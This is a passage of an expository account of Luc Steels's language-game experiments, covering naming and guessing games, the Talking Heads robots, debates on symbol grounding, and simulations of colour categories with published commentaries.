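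In the next version, the hearer raised the score of the link it had used after a success and lowered it after a failure. All 1,000 runs with two meanings then succeeded, in about 75 games on average, but many runs with more meanings did not. Kaplan tried three improvements:

- Lateral inhibition made agreement faster, but 6% of runs with ten meanings still failed to reach full success.
- A supply of at least five times as many words as meanings made agreement about as fast, and every run succeeded.
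- Showing the hearer the topic after a failure, so that it could strengthen the speaker's link, saved the most time. However, many runs became stuck, because this brings back some imitation.

All three together were fast and always succeeded. Without lateral inhibition, the other two were just as fast, but some runs with ten meanings failed. Lateral inhibition is thus useful mainly when hearers copy the speaker after a failure, as in Steels's games. Kaplan's agents reached full success without lateral inhibition when they had plenty of words and did not copy in this way. Physicists later removed the scores as well, and their agents still agreed on a name.

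### Newcomers and new objects

Steels, and Kaplan and colleagues, tested whether a lexicon survives when agents with empty tables replace experienced ones. With one replacement every 100 games, success stayed high and the preferred words did not change, but with one every 10 games, the lexicon disintegrated because newcomers invented their own words and no word had time to spread before the agents who knew it left.

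In the version with 20 agents and ten objects, if one agent is replaced every 100 games, an agent stays for about 2,000 games on average. It plays in about 200 of them, or 20 for each object. With a replacement every 10 games, it plays in only about 20 games, or two for each object. An agent may learn a word in one of those two games and then have just one chance to use it.

The limit depends on the conditions of the run. In the Talking Heads book, replacing one of 20 agents every 100 games, with 20 objects to name, lowered success somewhat but left the lexicon intact. When agents joined and none left, one arrival every 100 games reduced success to about 70%, and one every 50 games broke up the lexicon. Steels expects that such a group would form a new lexicon, with different words, if arrivals slowed.

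New objects had a similar effect. The population coped with one new object every 1,000 games, but success dropped sharply when one arrived every 100. When the rate fell again, success recovered faster than coherence. Agents had invented many competing names for the new objects, and they learned to understand these names before settling on one for each object.

Distance between agents also keeps different words in use. Steels placed 20 agents in three clusters and made nearby agents more likely to talk to each other. An agent in one cluster had scores of 0.95 for *mugu* and 0.50 for *ninu* as names for the same meaning. An agent in another cluster preferred *ninu*, with a score of 0.81, and its score for *mugu* had fallen to 0. Both agents used *go* and *tine* for two other meanings. Steels uses the term *interlingua* for the words that clusters share.

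### How a settled lexicon can change

A lexicon can outlast its speakers when agents are replaced slowly, but it is then too stable to model natural language. In a run by Steels and Kaplan, 20 agents developed names for ten objects, and one newcomer then replaced an old agent every 200 games. The population had turned over five times by game 30,000, but the lexicon had not changed. Real languages change even when nothing seems to require it. English speakers, for example, moved from "shall" to "will" to express the future, although "shall" worked well.

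Steels and Kaplan suggest that such changes begin with errors. In their model, a hearer may mistake which object the speaker is pointing to, a letter may change between speaker and hearer, or an agent may misread a score in its own table. To cope with these errors, hearers have to accept words that are close to the ones they know. This tolerance preserves variants, because if a speaker says *ludo* and the hearer knows only *mudo*, the game can still succeed and neither agent has a reason to change its word. In one run, *ludo* became the most popular name for an object, but *mudo* stayed in use even after the errors had stopped.

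Errors and tolerance produced variants but did not by themselves replace an established word. In the published example, all the agents first agreed on *bagi*. Once letters began to change at random, other forms appeared but remained rare. *Pagi* overtook *bagi* only when newcomers also began to replace old agents. *Kagi* and then *kugi* became the most popular word before the population settled on *kugo*. Each of these words differs from the previous one by a single letter, but *bagi* and *kugo* share only the *g*.

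In a companion run, Steels and Kaplan first introduced turnover without errors, with one newcomer every 100 games, and the lexicon did not change. They then gave each letter a 5% chance of changing. The lexicon stayed the same for a while, changed rapidly and became stable again. Success and coherence remained high throughout. Most agents agreed on a word at any one time, even as that word changed.

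Kaplan attributes the effect to how newcomers learn. A newcomer may learn a rare variant first and never have to give it up, because the other agents tolerate it. As older agents leave, their preferred form becomes less common and the variant can spread to later arrivals. In another of Kaplan's runs, *pifuro* gradually replaced *pifumo* in this way. Neither word worked better, so he calls the process natural drift.

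These experiments show that errors, tolerance and turnover are enough to cause change in the model, and that neither errors nor turnover caused it alone in the runs Steels and Kaplan describe. They do not show that real languages change for the same reasons. One of Steels and Kaplan's examples is the shift from *b* to *p* between Proto-Indo-European and the Germanic languages, which affected the same sound in many words. In the model, changing a letter in *bagi* has no effect on other words.

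Errors matter more while a lexicon is forming than after it has formed. In a test by Kaplan and colleagues, the hearer had a 70% chance of misidentifying the object the speaker was pointing to, and the agents developed no shared words. When the pointing became reliable, they soon developed some, and they kept them when the 70% error rate returned. By then the hearer could identify the object from the word even if it misread the pointing.

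### Separate matrices for sending and receiving

Steels's agents use one table to speak and to listen. In James Hurford's 1989 simulation, which Steels calls the earliest to study the origins of a lexicon, agents had two tables. One gave the probability of sending each signal for each meaning, and the other the probability of interpreting each signal as each meaning. The two tables were independent, so an agent could say *bako* for the ball but understand it as the cup.

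Hurford wanted to know why people normally use a word in the same sense in which they understand it. He calls such a two-way link a Saussurean sign, after the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, and a later essay of his, *Language Beyond Our Grasp*, describes it as an arbitrary mapping between sounds and meanings that works in both directions. Bruce MacLennan's agents had this property by design, since they looked up signals and situations in the same table. In Hurford's simulation, agents inherited one of three strategies for learning from others:

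- An Imitator copied how others sent signals and, separately, how they interpreted them.
- A Calculator chose its signals according to how others interpreted them, and its interpretations according to what others meant.
- A Saussurean copied how others sent signals and then interpreted each signal in line with its own use of it.

Steels reports in his survey that the two-way sign emerged through genetic evolution in this simulation. He adds that Michael Oliphant later identified conditions under which the sign does or does not emerge.

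Oliphant and John Batali returned to the problem in 1996 with a strategy close to Hurford's Calculator, which they called the *obverter*. An obverter does not say what most others say. It says what most others would understand. Suppose that 20 agents use and understand two words as follows:

| Word | Agents who say it for the ball | Agents who take it to mean the ball |
|---|---|---|
| *bako* | 12 | 7 |
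| *tiru* | 8 | 15 |

A newcomer who imitates the majority says *bako*, which 35% of the others understand, while an obverter says *tiru*, which 75% understand. When listening, an obverter takes a word to mean what others most often use it for. In both roles it adapts to what the others do in the opposite role, so it does not simply reproduce their inconsistencies.

The difficulty is finding out how other agents interpret words. De Jong and Steels note that in Oliphant's model, which builds on Hurford's, an agent adapts in a single step to what it has observed of how the population uses words and, for some methods, how it interprets them. An agent in the naming game meets one partner at a time and makes small changes after each game, but its scores come to contain similar information. Its score for *tiru* goes up when it says the word and is understood, which is the evidence an obverter needs,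 and also when it hears someone use the word and identifies the topic. The score therefore combines what others say with what they understand, and the agent cannot separate the two.

Two matrices are also useful for describing a whole population, even if each agent has only one table. Kaplan follows Oliphant and Batali in counting how many agents prefer each word for each meaning and how many prefer each meaning for each word. His example has 20 agents:

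| | Say word 1 | Say word 2 | Interpret word 1 this way | Interpret word 2 this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning 1 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Meaning 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 11 |

The expected success for meaning 1 is (14/20 × 12/20) + (6/20 × 9/20) = 0.555. For meaning 2 it is (4/20 × 8/20) + (16/20 × 11/20) = 0.52, so the average is about 0.54. Most agents prefer one word for meaning 1 and the other for meaning 2, and most interpret each word as the matching meaning. Yet the agents would understand each other only slightly more often than if hearers guessed between the two meanings.

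### What a table cannot do

A table contains only the links that an agent has made. If 20 agents have agreed on names for 20 objects and a new object appears, its row in each table is empty. The agents have to invent another word and spread it, even if the new object looks almost exactly like one they can already name.

The table does not record similarity between meanings either, so reordering its rows would not change what the agents do. An agent that has words for "red" and "blue" cannot use them to work out what to call orange or purple. The 1998 model measures distances between objects and between words, but only to handle unclear pointing and misheard words, not to give neighboring objects similar names.

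Tables therefore need many words when meanings combine. Eight colours, five shapes and three sizes give 120 combinations, so a table with one row for each needs 120 words, whereas naming each colour, shape and size separately would need only 16. In Kaplan's runs, agents needed about 20 times as many games for ten times as many meanings. Kaplan and colleagues write that their results do not depend on treating words and meanings as indivisible. That may be true of how a group comes to agree on links, but a table of this kind gives an agent no way to understand a new combination from its parts.

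The experimenter supplies the rows of the table. Every agent in these simulations has the same list of objects and recognises each one without error, so two agents who disagree about a word are still choosing from the same meanings. A robot that sees through a camera has to work out which objects are in front of it and how they differ before it has any meanings to put in a table.

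## Robots and the Talking Heads, which named what their cameras saw

In a naming game where the speaker's pointing is perfectly clear, the word makes no difference to which object the hearer chooses. Andrew Smith, who studied language evolution at the University of Edinburgh, called this the *signal redundancy paradox*, because agents that can convey meanings directly don't need signals.

The objection does not affect one result of the naming game, that agents who start with different words come to prefer the same ones. But with clear pointing they could have succeeded in every game without words, so their success does not show that the words conveyed any information.

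### The guessing game as a reply

In the guessing game, the speaker points only after a failure, so the hearer first has to find the topic from the word and the scene. This answers the objection for every game that succeeds. In a scene with three objects, a hearer that ignored the word and guessed at random would be right a third of the time, so success well above that rate has to come from the word. When the speaker does point, the word is as redundant as in a naming game, but the hearer learns it for use in later games, where the speaker won't point before the hearer guesses.

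The agents therefore still need a second way of picking out an object, such as pointing, at least at the start. In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues list this among the conditions for a vocabulary to form, but add that it matters less once the agents share some words. Agents in Smith's simulations had neither pointing nor feedback. They worked out meanings by comparing the situations in which they heard a word, and they communicated best when they had formed similar categories.

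Pointing also shows the hearer only the object, so the hearer has to guess what the word means. A scene might have a triangle at the lower left and a rectangle at the upper right. The speaker calls the triangle *lu*, meaning "low". The hearer does not know the word, sees the speaker point to the triangle, and stores *lu* as "left". The next time they see this scene, the game succeeds, and neither agent can discover that they mean different things. Only a scene with the low object on the right will expose the difference, because the hearer will then pick the wrong object. Steels compares this to a story by the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which an anthropologist hears a speaker of an unknown language say *gavagai* and cannot tell whether it means a rabbit, an animal running past or something white and furry.

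### How an agent makes its own categories

An agent needs categories such as "low" and "left" before it can express them. In the naming game the experimenter supplied the categories, but in the guessing game each agent builds its own. It does this by playing what Steels calls the *discrimination game* alone, before it looks for a word.

The vision software measures every object on several *sensory channels*, such as horizontal position, height, area and redness, and scales each measurement to between 0 and 1. Each channel has a tree of categories. The first split divides the channel at 0.5, which gives "left" and "right" for horizontal position, and later splits halve these regions. A category can serve as the meaning if the topic falls inside its region and every other object falls outside.

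Suppose three objects have grey values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, and the first is the topic. The split at 0.5 leaves the topic in the upper half with the third object. The next split, at 0.75, separates the two, so the region from 0.5 to 0.75 isolates the topic. If no tree has a branch that does this, the game fails and the agent splits one of the regions it has just used. The choice of region is largely arbitrary, so the new branch may not help. The agent counts how often it uses each category and how often that leads to success, and it eventually deletes useless branches.

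Often several categories isolate the topic. The agent then prefers a single category to a combination and a broad category to a narrow one, and it takes past success into account. It also favours the channel on which the topic stands out most. In one of Steels's scenes with three rectangles, the topic has a grey value of 0.97 and the others have 0.22 and 0.19, so the smallest difference is 0.75. On width, the next best channel, it is only 0.39. A hearer with the same preference will probably guess that a new word for this rectangle means "dark". Steels and colleagues found that without such limits the hearer had too many possible meanings to consider, and the agents did not reach a highly coherent lexicon.

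Steels presents these trees as an alternative to both rationalism, which holds that basic categories are innate, and empiricism, which holds that people abstract them from examples. He argues against the empiricists that large things have almost nothing in common, since a large mouse is much smaller than a small elephant. His agents draw a distinction when they need one and keep it if it proves useful, rather than searching for common features.

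Steels concludes that such categories are neither innate nor learned. His denial that they are learned is mostly a choice of words, because an agent's categories depend on what it has seen. In the later paper, he and his colleagues write that a new category comes from "a learning process". The claim that the categories are not innate also needs qualifying, because the programmers chose the channels, and an agent without a channel for texture could not form a category for it.

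The method works even though the agents do not all end up with the same categories. In a run with ten agents, the share of successful discrimination games rose to nearly 100% within 5,000 games, while the overlap between the agents' sets of categories reached only about 75%.

### One game from image to word

In a game that Steels reproduces from 24 February 2000, two cameras face a white board with coloured shapes on it. They stand about a metre apart, so they never record quite the same image. The speaker moves its camera at random until it finds an area with at least two clear shapes, and the hearer then turns its own camera to the same place. Each agent's software looks for edges and for patches of similar colour, and treats each coherent patch as an object unless it is too small. Here both agents find a blue, a red and a green object, and the speaker chooses the blue one. These are some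 of their measurements, with the speaker's value first and the hearer's second:

| Object | Horizontal position | Height | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (topic) | 0.37 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.39 / 0.39 |
| Red | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Green | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On the blue channel, the first split leaves all three objects in the lower half. The second split, at 0.25, separates the topic from the other two, so the speaker's meaning is the region from 0.25 to 0.5. Horizontal position would have isolated the topic after one split, but on that channel the topic is only 0.14 from the nearest object, compared with 0.39 on the blue channel. The gap is even wider on the yellow channel, but the program apparently skips channels on which the topic measures zero, a rule that appears in a list of repairs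 Kaplan sent to the team.

The speaker has three words for its category, *xagadude*, *nibidesu* and *tetipi*, each with a score of 0, and picks *xagadude* at random. The hearer does not have that word, so the game fails and the speaker points its camera at the blue object. The hearer plays its own discrimination game, arrives at the same region of the blue channel, and stores *xagadude* with that meaning.

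The match was not inevitable. "Left" would also have singled out the blue object for both agents. "Tall" would have singled it out only for the hearer, because the hearer's camera measured its height as 0.50 and the speaker's measured it as 0.48. The first split falls between these values, so even agents with identical trees can put the same object in different categories.

### A table whose rows differ between agents

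Agents still keep an association table and change its scores much as they do in the naming game. But each row is now a category from the agent's own trees, and new rows appear as the trees grow. Steels prints the lexicons of two simulated agents after 100 and 500 games. In this selection, a dash means that the agent had no link, or none with a score above zero:

| Category | Word | Agent 1, 100 games | Agent 2, 100 games | Agent 1, 500 games | Agent 2, 500 games |
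|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | *suwaxugo* | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tall | *kusone* | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Left | *vapola* | – | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Right | *gonapa* | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Very short | *tawube* | – | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Very tall | *bowaluro* | – | – | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The two agents named the broad distinctions first. By game 500, they succeeded in almost every game, although they still had some fine distinctions of width that neither had named.

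An agent with a word for "short" can apply it to a short object it has never seen, whereas agents in the naming game needed a new word for every new object. Combinations of categories remain a problem. Steels and colleagues give the example of *malewina*, which might mean "high up, far to the left and not very red", although no part of the word stands for any part of that meaning.

Coherence is also harder to define because the agents no longer share a list of meanings. An experimenter has to match their categories by channel and region. In the Talking Heads experiment, some agents took *down* to mean the lower half of the scene, others the lowest quarter and others the lowest eighth. These count as three meanings, although in many scenes a hearer would pick the same object under all three.

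Words affect the categories in turn. A category gains credit when an agent uses it in a successful game, so agents come to prefer distinctions that others have words for. Steels offers this as an answer to a puzzle he takes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which is that people need shared categories before they can talk but seem to need talk to develop them. His agents start with categories that are only roughly alike, which is enough for some games to succeed, and those successes make the categories more alike.

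### Lego robots that had to find each other first

The first robots to play language games had no cameras. In *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents*, Steels and Vogt describe a 1997 experiment with two of the Brussels Lego vehicles. Each was 30 centimetres long, sensed light and infrared, and sent its words by radio.

Most of the work went into steps that a simulation can skip. To start a game, the speaker drove towards the other robot's infrared light until the reading began to fall, and the hearer then turned to face the speaker. Each robot made a full turn while recording its sensor readings. The robots could not recognise objects directly, so each assumed that it was facing something wherever the readings from its paired left and right sensors crossed. The speaker pointed by turning towards the topic, or by staying still if it was itself the topic. It had an infrared light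 on each of its four sides, and the hearer counted how many swept past to work out the direction to within a quarter of a circle.

The robots completed these steps about 75% of the time and played just over three games a minute. In one experiment of about 45 games, they agreed on what was around them in 88.5% of cases but recognised each other as the topic only 31% of the time. They did poorly with other objects, though they were improving.

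The hearer in this experiment saw the speaker point before it heard the word, so Smith's objection applies in full. Success meant only that the hearer's table linked the word to a category that fitted the topic it had already identified. The experiment also showed that two robots sharing a name for one of them have to give it different meanings. In game 43, one robot successfully used the word *a b* for itself. It linked the word to a built-in category, "self", while its partner linked it to the light readings by which it recognised the first robot.

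Vogt (2015), in *How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary*, a thesis he defended in 2000, compared three types of game on such robots:

- In the *observational game*, the hearer knows the topic before it hears the word.
- In the guessing game, the hearer has to choose an object and gets feedback afterwards.
- In the *selfish game*, the hearer gets neither help beforehand nor feedback afterwards, and has only the word and the scene.

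The signal redundancy objection does not apply to the selfish game, but that game did not work properly on the robots. Vogt and Hans Coumans later got it to work in a simulation. Vogt also discovered that psychologists already called the game's learning method *cross-situational learning*. If a hearer hears *bako* while seeing a red square and a blue circle, and again while seeing a red triangle and a green star, it can infer that *bako* means "red", the only one of these features present both times.

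A mathematical model that Vogt contributed to shows that this method can handle very many candidate meanings, but only under ideal assumptions. It becomes much less powerful with robots, with many agents, or when a few words are very common and most are rare. Vogt concludes that under these conditions a learner needs pointing or correction to acquire a vocabulary of human size. There is therefore a good practical reason to include pointing in the guessing game, even though agents can in principle do without it.

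### The Talking Heads in public, 1999

The Lego robots were too unreliable for long experiments, and Vogt recalls spending much of his time repairing them. Cameras on fixed stands solved this problem, although they could not move around or manipulate objects. *The origins of syntax in visually grounded robotic agents* (Steels, 1998) describes an early version with two black-and-white cameras. They tracked robots around the Brussels enclosure or were pointed at still scenes, including one with a horse, a house and a wooden puppet. The public version had colour cameras and a white board with geometric shapes, which standard vision software could handle.

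An agent in this experiment was a piece of software with its own trees and word scores. A server could send it over the Internet to a pair of cameras in another city, where it used one camera as its body during a game. Two agents had to be at the same site to play, but a few pairs of cameras could serve thousands of agents in turn. Anyone could create an agent on the project's website, choose its route and teach it words. The website did not reveal what the agents' words meant, because Steels wanted people to learn the language for themselves.

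The first series opened in late June 1999 at an art exhibition in Antwerp, with further cameras in Brussels and Paris. At first the agents made little progress. On 28 June, Steels found that the Paris cameras were badly misaligned, that the software mistook reflections on the board for objects, and that the scenes were too complex even for people to have played the game. The next day, he and Kaplan discovered that the code hearers used to find the object a speaker was pointing at did not work. A day after they fixed it, the Paris agents were beginning to share words for left, right, up and down. The repair accidentally tested the claim that a new vocabulary needs reliable pointing, although the team had also improved the lighting and simplified the scenes at almost the same time.

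The series ran for four months. In that time, just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games and created 8,000 words and 500 concepts. With two agents in every game, each took part in about 400 on average. Most words soon disappeared, and about 100 formed a core vocabulary. Eight of these accounted for some 80% of use:

| Position | Word | Colour | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | *gorewa* | Red | *rouge* |
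| Bottom | *down* | Green | *kazozo* |
| Left | *wogglesplat* | Blue | *wegirira* |
| Right | *sesubipu* | Light | *empty* |

Communicative success was mostly between 70% and 80% over the first 200,000 games, with occasional sharp drops when something went wrong at a site. Every scene had at least two objects, so a hearer that guessed at random would have been right at most half the time. The agents did better than that while new agents kept arriving and members of the public kept adding words, but they did not match the near-perfect success of the two simulated agents.

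Some of the leading words clearly came from people. *Wogglesplat* probably did too, since agents built their own words from simple syllables such as *wa* and *bi*. A user could introduce a word but not control its meaning. Steels noticed that the Paris agents were using *green* for red, and taught his own agents *rouge* instead. A user also introduced *droite*, French for "right". For a time, some agents linked it to vertical position, presumably because they had learnt it from objects that were both to the right and near one edge of the board. Most agents eventually took it to mean the right-hand quarter of the scene.

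Agents sometimes attached different meanings to the same word. *Bozopite* meant "large" to some and "wide" to others, and the two groups understood each other as long as the large objects were also the wide ones. After they saw scenes in which the large objects were not the wide ones, "large" became the dominant meaning.

Steels writes that keeping the experiment running prevented his team from gathering and analysing the data properly. The experiment shows that the whole system could sustain a vocabulary under difficult conditions, but not how much each part contributed. For example, the team did not run a second population without human teachers, so some of the agreement may have come from people who taught their agents the same words.

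### Trains in London and an attack by users

A second series began in January 2000 with an exhibition in Cambridge and London, and soon included other cities. The best-attended site was the Palais de la Découverte, a science museum in Paris, where some 300,000 people saw the cameras at work. The series started badly because too many agents arrived at once. In 1999 the population had grown gradually and had a solid lexicon after a week. Steels and colleagues conclude that a group should start small but can grow almost without limit once it has a vocabulary.

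At the London site, underground trains ran beneath the gallery, and every few minutes their vibrations shifted the cameras slightly. The agents pointed less and less accurately, their success rate fell sharply, and their vocabularies at times became chaotic.

This seems to contradict the earlier simulation, in which agents kept their established words even when hearers often misread the pointing, but those two agents always had the same objects in front of them. Angus McIntyre, who designed the software that moved agents between sites, explained to users that badly misaligned cameras ended up pointed at entirely different things. The object the speaker was talking about might then be outside the hearer's view, in which case knowing the word did not help.

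Meanwhile, some users, whom Steels identifies as mostly students at the University of Hull, ran their own experiment. They noticed that the Paris site was the most stable, sent their agents there together and taught them all the same words. At one point they owned 16 of the 20 agents on the Paris server, and by their own count 9 of the 20 leading words were theirs. They called such a group a tribe and discussed letting two tribes meet to see whether the agents would learn both languages. Their success shows how easily people can choose a population's words by coordinating outside the games, which the agents cannot do.

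Some users also taught their agents obscene words, which spread like any others. Schoolchildren visited the exhibitions, so the team removed these words and restricted what users could do. Some of the users responded by bypassing the system that scheduled the agents and attacking the servers. This account comes from Steels, who was a party to the dispute. He found the episode more informative about sociology and anthropology than about science or engineering, and he advises against running such experiments in public again.

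Steels also claims the experiment confirms that a shared language needs empathy, respect and a common purpose, but the events he describes do not support this. The agents have no empathy, and they followed the rules equally well with obscene words and polite ones. When their vocabularies broke down, he and his colleagues mainly blamed misaligned cameras and overcrowding.

### Grants, Sony and the collapse of 2009

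Steels ended the installations around 2002, because they took a lot of time and he had little more to learn from them. Funding had been difficult from the start, as European research programmes in the mid-1990s increasingly wanted short-term projects with a commercial product. Reviewers rejected his proposals and cut off projects already under way, which put his Brussels laboratory at risk. Mario Tokoro, who directed Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in Tokyo, then secured stable funding from the company. At the end of 1996, Steels set up an offshoot of that laboratory in Paris, where he did most of the Talking Heads work. A Belgian government grant paid for the work in Brussels.

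Sony also gave the researchers access to better robots, first the dog-like Aibo and later the humanoid QRIO. From about 2004, two European projects, ECAgents and then ALEAR, paid for a new team. Funding collapsed again around 2009. By 2014, Steels had a small group across Barcelona, Paris and Brussels, but he still called its finances precarious. Researchers in Brussels have since studied the same questions using neural networks.

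Steels writes that this cycle of boom and bust slowed the research, although it also gave successive groups of young researchers a chance. It also affected their methods. Vogt moved to a laboratory without robots and continued in simulation, where he could test larger groups faster but without a physical world. According to Steels, linguistics journals routinely rejected papers on computer and robot models of language evolution as irrelevant to human language, while artificial life conferences welcomed them from the beginning.

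### Whether the symbol grounding problem is solved

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who use it. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, so a learner who starts with none never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and proposed that some symbols must connect to the world through perception.

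Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved in the title of a 2008 book chapter. His main evidence was that robots can form their own categories, connect them to camera images and agree on words for them, without a person supplying the symbols or their meanings. He also argued that the debate had confused two kinds of symbol, the tokens a program manipulates and the symbols people use to convey meaning. He had been more cautious in the Talking Heads book, where he wrote that the public should judge what such agents can do, because designers are "all too keen to call their systems intelligent".

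The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had already set a stricter standard in 2005. Under their *zero semantical commitment condition*, a solution may neither build meanings into an agent nor let anyone supply them from outside. They reviewed the existing proposals, including one by Vogt, and found that none satisfied it. The Talking Heads would probably fail it too. Their programmers did not build in the category "red", but they decided in advance that redness was worth measuring and provided a channel for it. They also wrote the rule that makes a hearer treat pointing as a correction.

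Vincent Müller, another philosopher, replied in 2015 that no system could meet this condition, not even the one Taddeo and Floridi proposed. After considering Steels's proposal too, he argued that the sensible task is to explain and reproduce what meaning does in behaviour. By that measure, the guessing game succeeded on a small scale, because an agent that had learnt *kazozo* could use it to find the green shape in an arrangement it had never seen.

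Vogt defends a position close to Steels's. He adopts Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, in which a symbol has a meaning by definition. Grounding then becomes the technical problem of connecting a robot's symbols to what it senses, which a single robot can in principle solve. Vogt thinks that getting a group to share its symbols, a problem he calls *social symbol grounding*, is much harder. Harnad's followers can object that the definition assumes what Harnad wanted to explain, namely how a symbol comes to have a meaning for the system that uses it.

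Harnad himself has held that grounding may be necessary for meaning but not sufficient. A robot could pick out the right object every time and still understand nothing, like the man John Searle imagined, who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language. Success rates cannot settle whether the robot understands, because it would get the same score either way.

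## Colour words and the categories behind them

Agents in the Talking Heads experiment seemed to make their categories more alike by talking, but Steels did not run the same agents without words for comparison. Steels and Belpaeme made that comparison for colour in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (2005). They began with three accounts of how speakers of a language come to share a category such as "red". Nativists hold that people are born with it. Empiricists hold that people with similar eyes and surroundings each learn it independently. On either view, a child only has to attach words to categories it already shares with others. Culturalists hold that neither explanation is enough, and that talking makes people's categories more alike.

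Colour is a good test because the evidence from human languages is disputed. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in 1969 that the best examples of basic colour words are the same in all languages. Later work with the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea found that their best examples were quite different from those of English speakers.

### How an agent divides up colours

Ten agents see samples from a set of 1,269 standard colour chips. Software converts the light each chip reflects into three numbers, for lightness, red–green and yellow–blue. The distance between two chips in this colour space roughly matches how different they look to a person. All agents get the same numbers for the same chip.

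The Talking Heads agents split each measurement with a tree, but here each category is a small network of units. A unit has a central colour and responds less to colours further away:

z = exp(−d² / 200)

Here *d* is the distance from the centre. The response is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.01 at a distance of 30. A category's total is the sum of its units' responses, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, and a colour belongs to the category with the highest total. A category with several units can cover an irregular region.

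An agent plays the discrimination game with four chips, one of which is the topic. If it succeeds, it raises the weights in the category that isolated the topic. If it fails, it usually creates a new category centred on the topic, but once it succeeds in at least 95% of games, it responds to a failure by adding a unit at the topic's colour to the category that fits best. All weights shrink a little after every game, so unused categories fade.

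### How a failed game changes a category

In the guessing game, agents also link categories to words, with scores that start at 0.5 and move in steps of 0.1. A game can fail in three main ways:

- The speaker has no category that isolates the topic. It says nothing, and creates or extends a category.
- The hearer does not know the word. The speaker points to the topic, and the hearer links the word to a category that isolates it. If it has none, it creates one centred on the topic.
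- The hearer knows the word but picks the wrong chip. Both agents lower the score of the link they used, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer adapts its category.

The article does not specify this last adaptation, but its general method is to add a unit at the topic's colour. Suppose the hearer links *bako* to a category with one unit of weight 1. The topic is 30 from the unit's centre, and another chip is 25 away on the other side. The category's response is 0.011 to the topic and 0.044 to the other chip, so the hearer wrongly picks the other chip. If the hearer then adds a unit of weight 1 at the topic, the response to the topic rises to 1.011, while the response to the other chip stays at 0.044. The hearer will choose correctly the next time it hears *bako* in this scene. The word's score has meanwhile fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

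As in the Talking Heads experiment, a successful game also strengthens the category behind the word, here by raising its weights.

### Evolution, solitary learning and talk compared

Steels and Belpaeme compared agents by *category variance*. For each pair of agents, they matched every category to the nearest one in the other agent's set and combined the distances. Identical sets score 0. They ran five separate populations under each condition:

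| Condition | Variance within a population | Variance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns alone | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Categories evolve genetically, without words | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |
| Agents learn categories and words together | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |

The measure also falls when agents have more categories, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

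Agents that learned alone came to discriminate colours almost perfectly, but with different categories. This counts against the empiricist account only if the agents saw realistic colours, but the chips they were shown had no natural pattern. Steels and Belpaeme therefore repeated the test with 25,000 pixels from photographs of nature and as many from photographs of towns. With a standard clustering method, using the photographs roughly halved the variance between sets of categories. Similar surroundings help people to form similar categories, but in these simulations they did not make the categories the same.

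In the genetic condition, agents kept the same categories for life. The better half of each generation survived and left one mutated copy each. One set of categories soon took over, as a nativist would expect, but the population needed about 20 generations to adjust to four new colours, whereas agents that learned needed about two dozen games. In a commentary printed with the article, Chris Westbury and Geoff Hollis objected that the design favoured agreement, because the population was small and successful parents had fewer mutated offspring. The authors replied that they had deliberately chosen the simplest model of evolution.

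Agents that learned words and categories together succeeded in about 90% of guessing games. Some games still failed because two agents can put a colour near a boundary in different categories. Steels and Belpaeme conclude that agents do not need shared categories before they can share words, and that learning categories first would leave their categories too different for them to communicate. This supports the culturalist account as a possible mechanism. But separate populations did not arrive at the same categories in any of the three conditions, although human languages often have similar ones.

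### The commentaries

Michael Webster and Paul Kay argued that people show the opposite pattern. They used the World Color Survey, which recorded how an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named colours. Speakers of the same language differed much more in their best examples of "red", "green", "blue" and "yellow" than the average choices differed between languages. The wavelength that speakers of one language pick as pure green can vary by more than 80 nanometres, enough for one person's green to be another's yellow or blue.

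Steels and Belpaeme accepted these findings and narrowed their claim to people who talk to each other repeatedly, such as a family or a team of designers. They predicted that the categories of people in such a group would converge, but admitted that there was almost no evidence on this. The narrower claim keeps their mechanism, but the simulated population no longer represents a whole language.

Thomas Wachtler considered it almost trivial that agents become more alike when anything links them. He also pointed to colour-blind people, who use the ordinary colour words although they cannot have the same categories as everyone else. Many do not know they are colour-blind until someone tests them. Kimberly Jameson similarly objected that all the agents had identical vision, whereas people's vision varies.

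The authors answered with an experiment by their student Joris Bleys, who gave each agent slightly different colour vision. Communicative success was about the same as before, but category variance rose from 3.18 to 6.45. They took this as evidence that their mechanism works despite individual differences. The result also supports part of Wachtler's point, since the agents communicated about as well with categories that were much less alike.

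Other commentators questioned the game itself. Paul Vogt and Andrew Smith noted that children get little correction and learn colour words slowly. By one estimate, they need over 1,000 trials to learn "red", "green" and "yellow". The authors replied that the agents' feedback is practical, as when a mother asks for a cookie, gets a doll and tries again. Stevan Harnad objected that language did not evolve for picking out one of several objects in plain view, which people can do by pointing. The authors answered that two people hunting for mushrooms in a forest play a guessing game when one says "don't eat the yellow ones".

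The strongest support came from Jules Davidoff and Claudio Luzzatti, who described patients who had lost their colour words after brain damage. Although their colour vision was normal, they could not sort colours into groups. One patient could easily sort animals into British and foreign, but matched each colour to its nearest neighbour until sometimes all the colours were in one pile. This suggests that people need words to group colours, which is a stronger claim than that of Steels and Belpaeme, whose agents formed categories without words.

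### Many perceptual categories, few names

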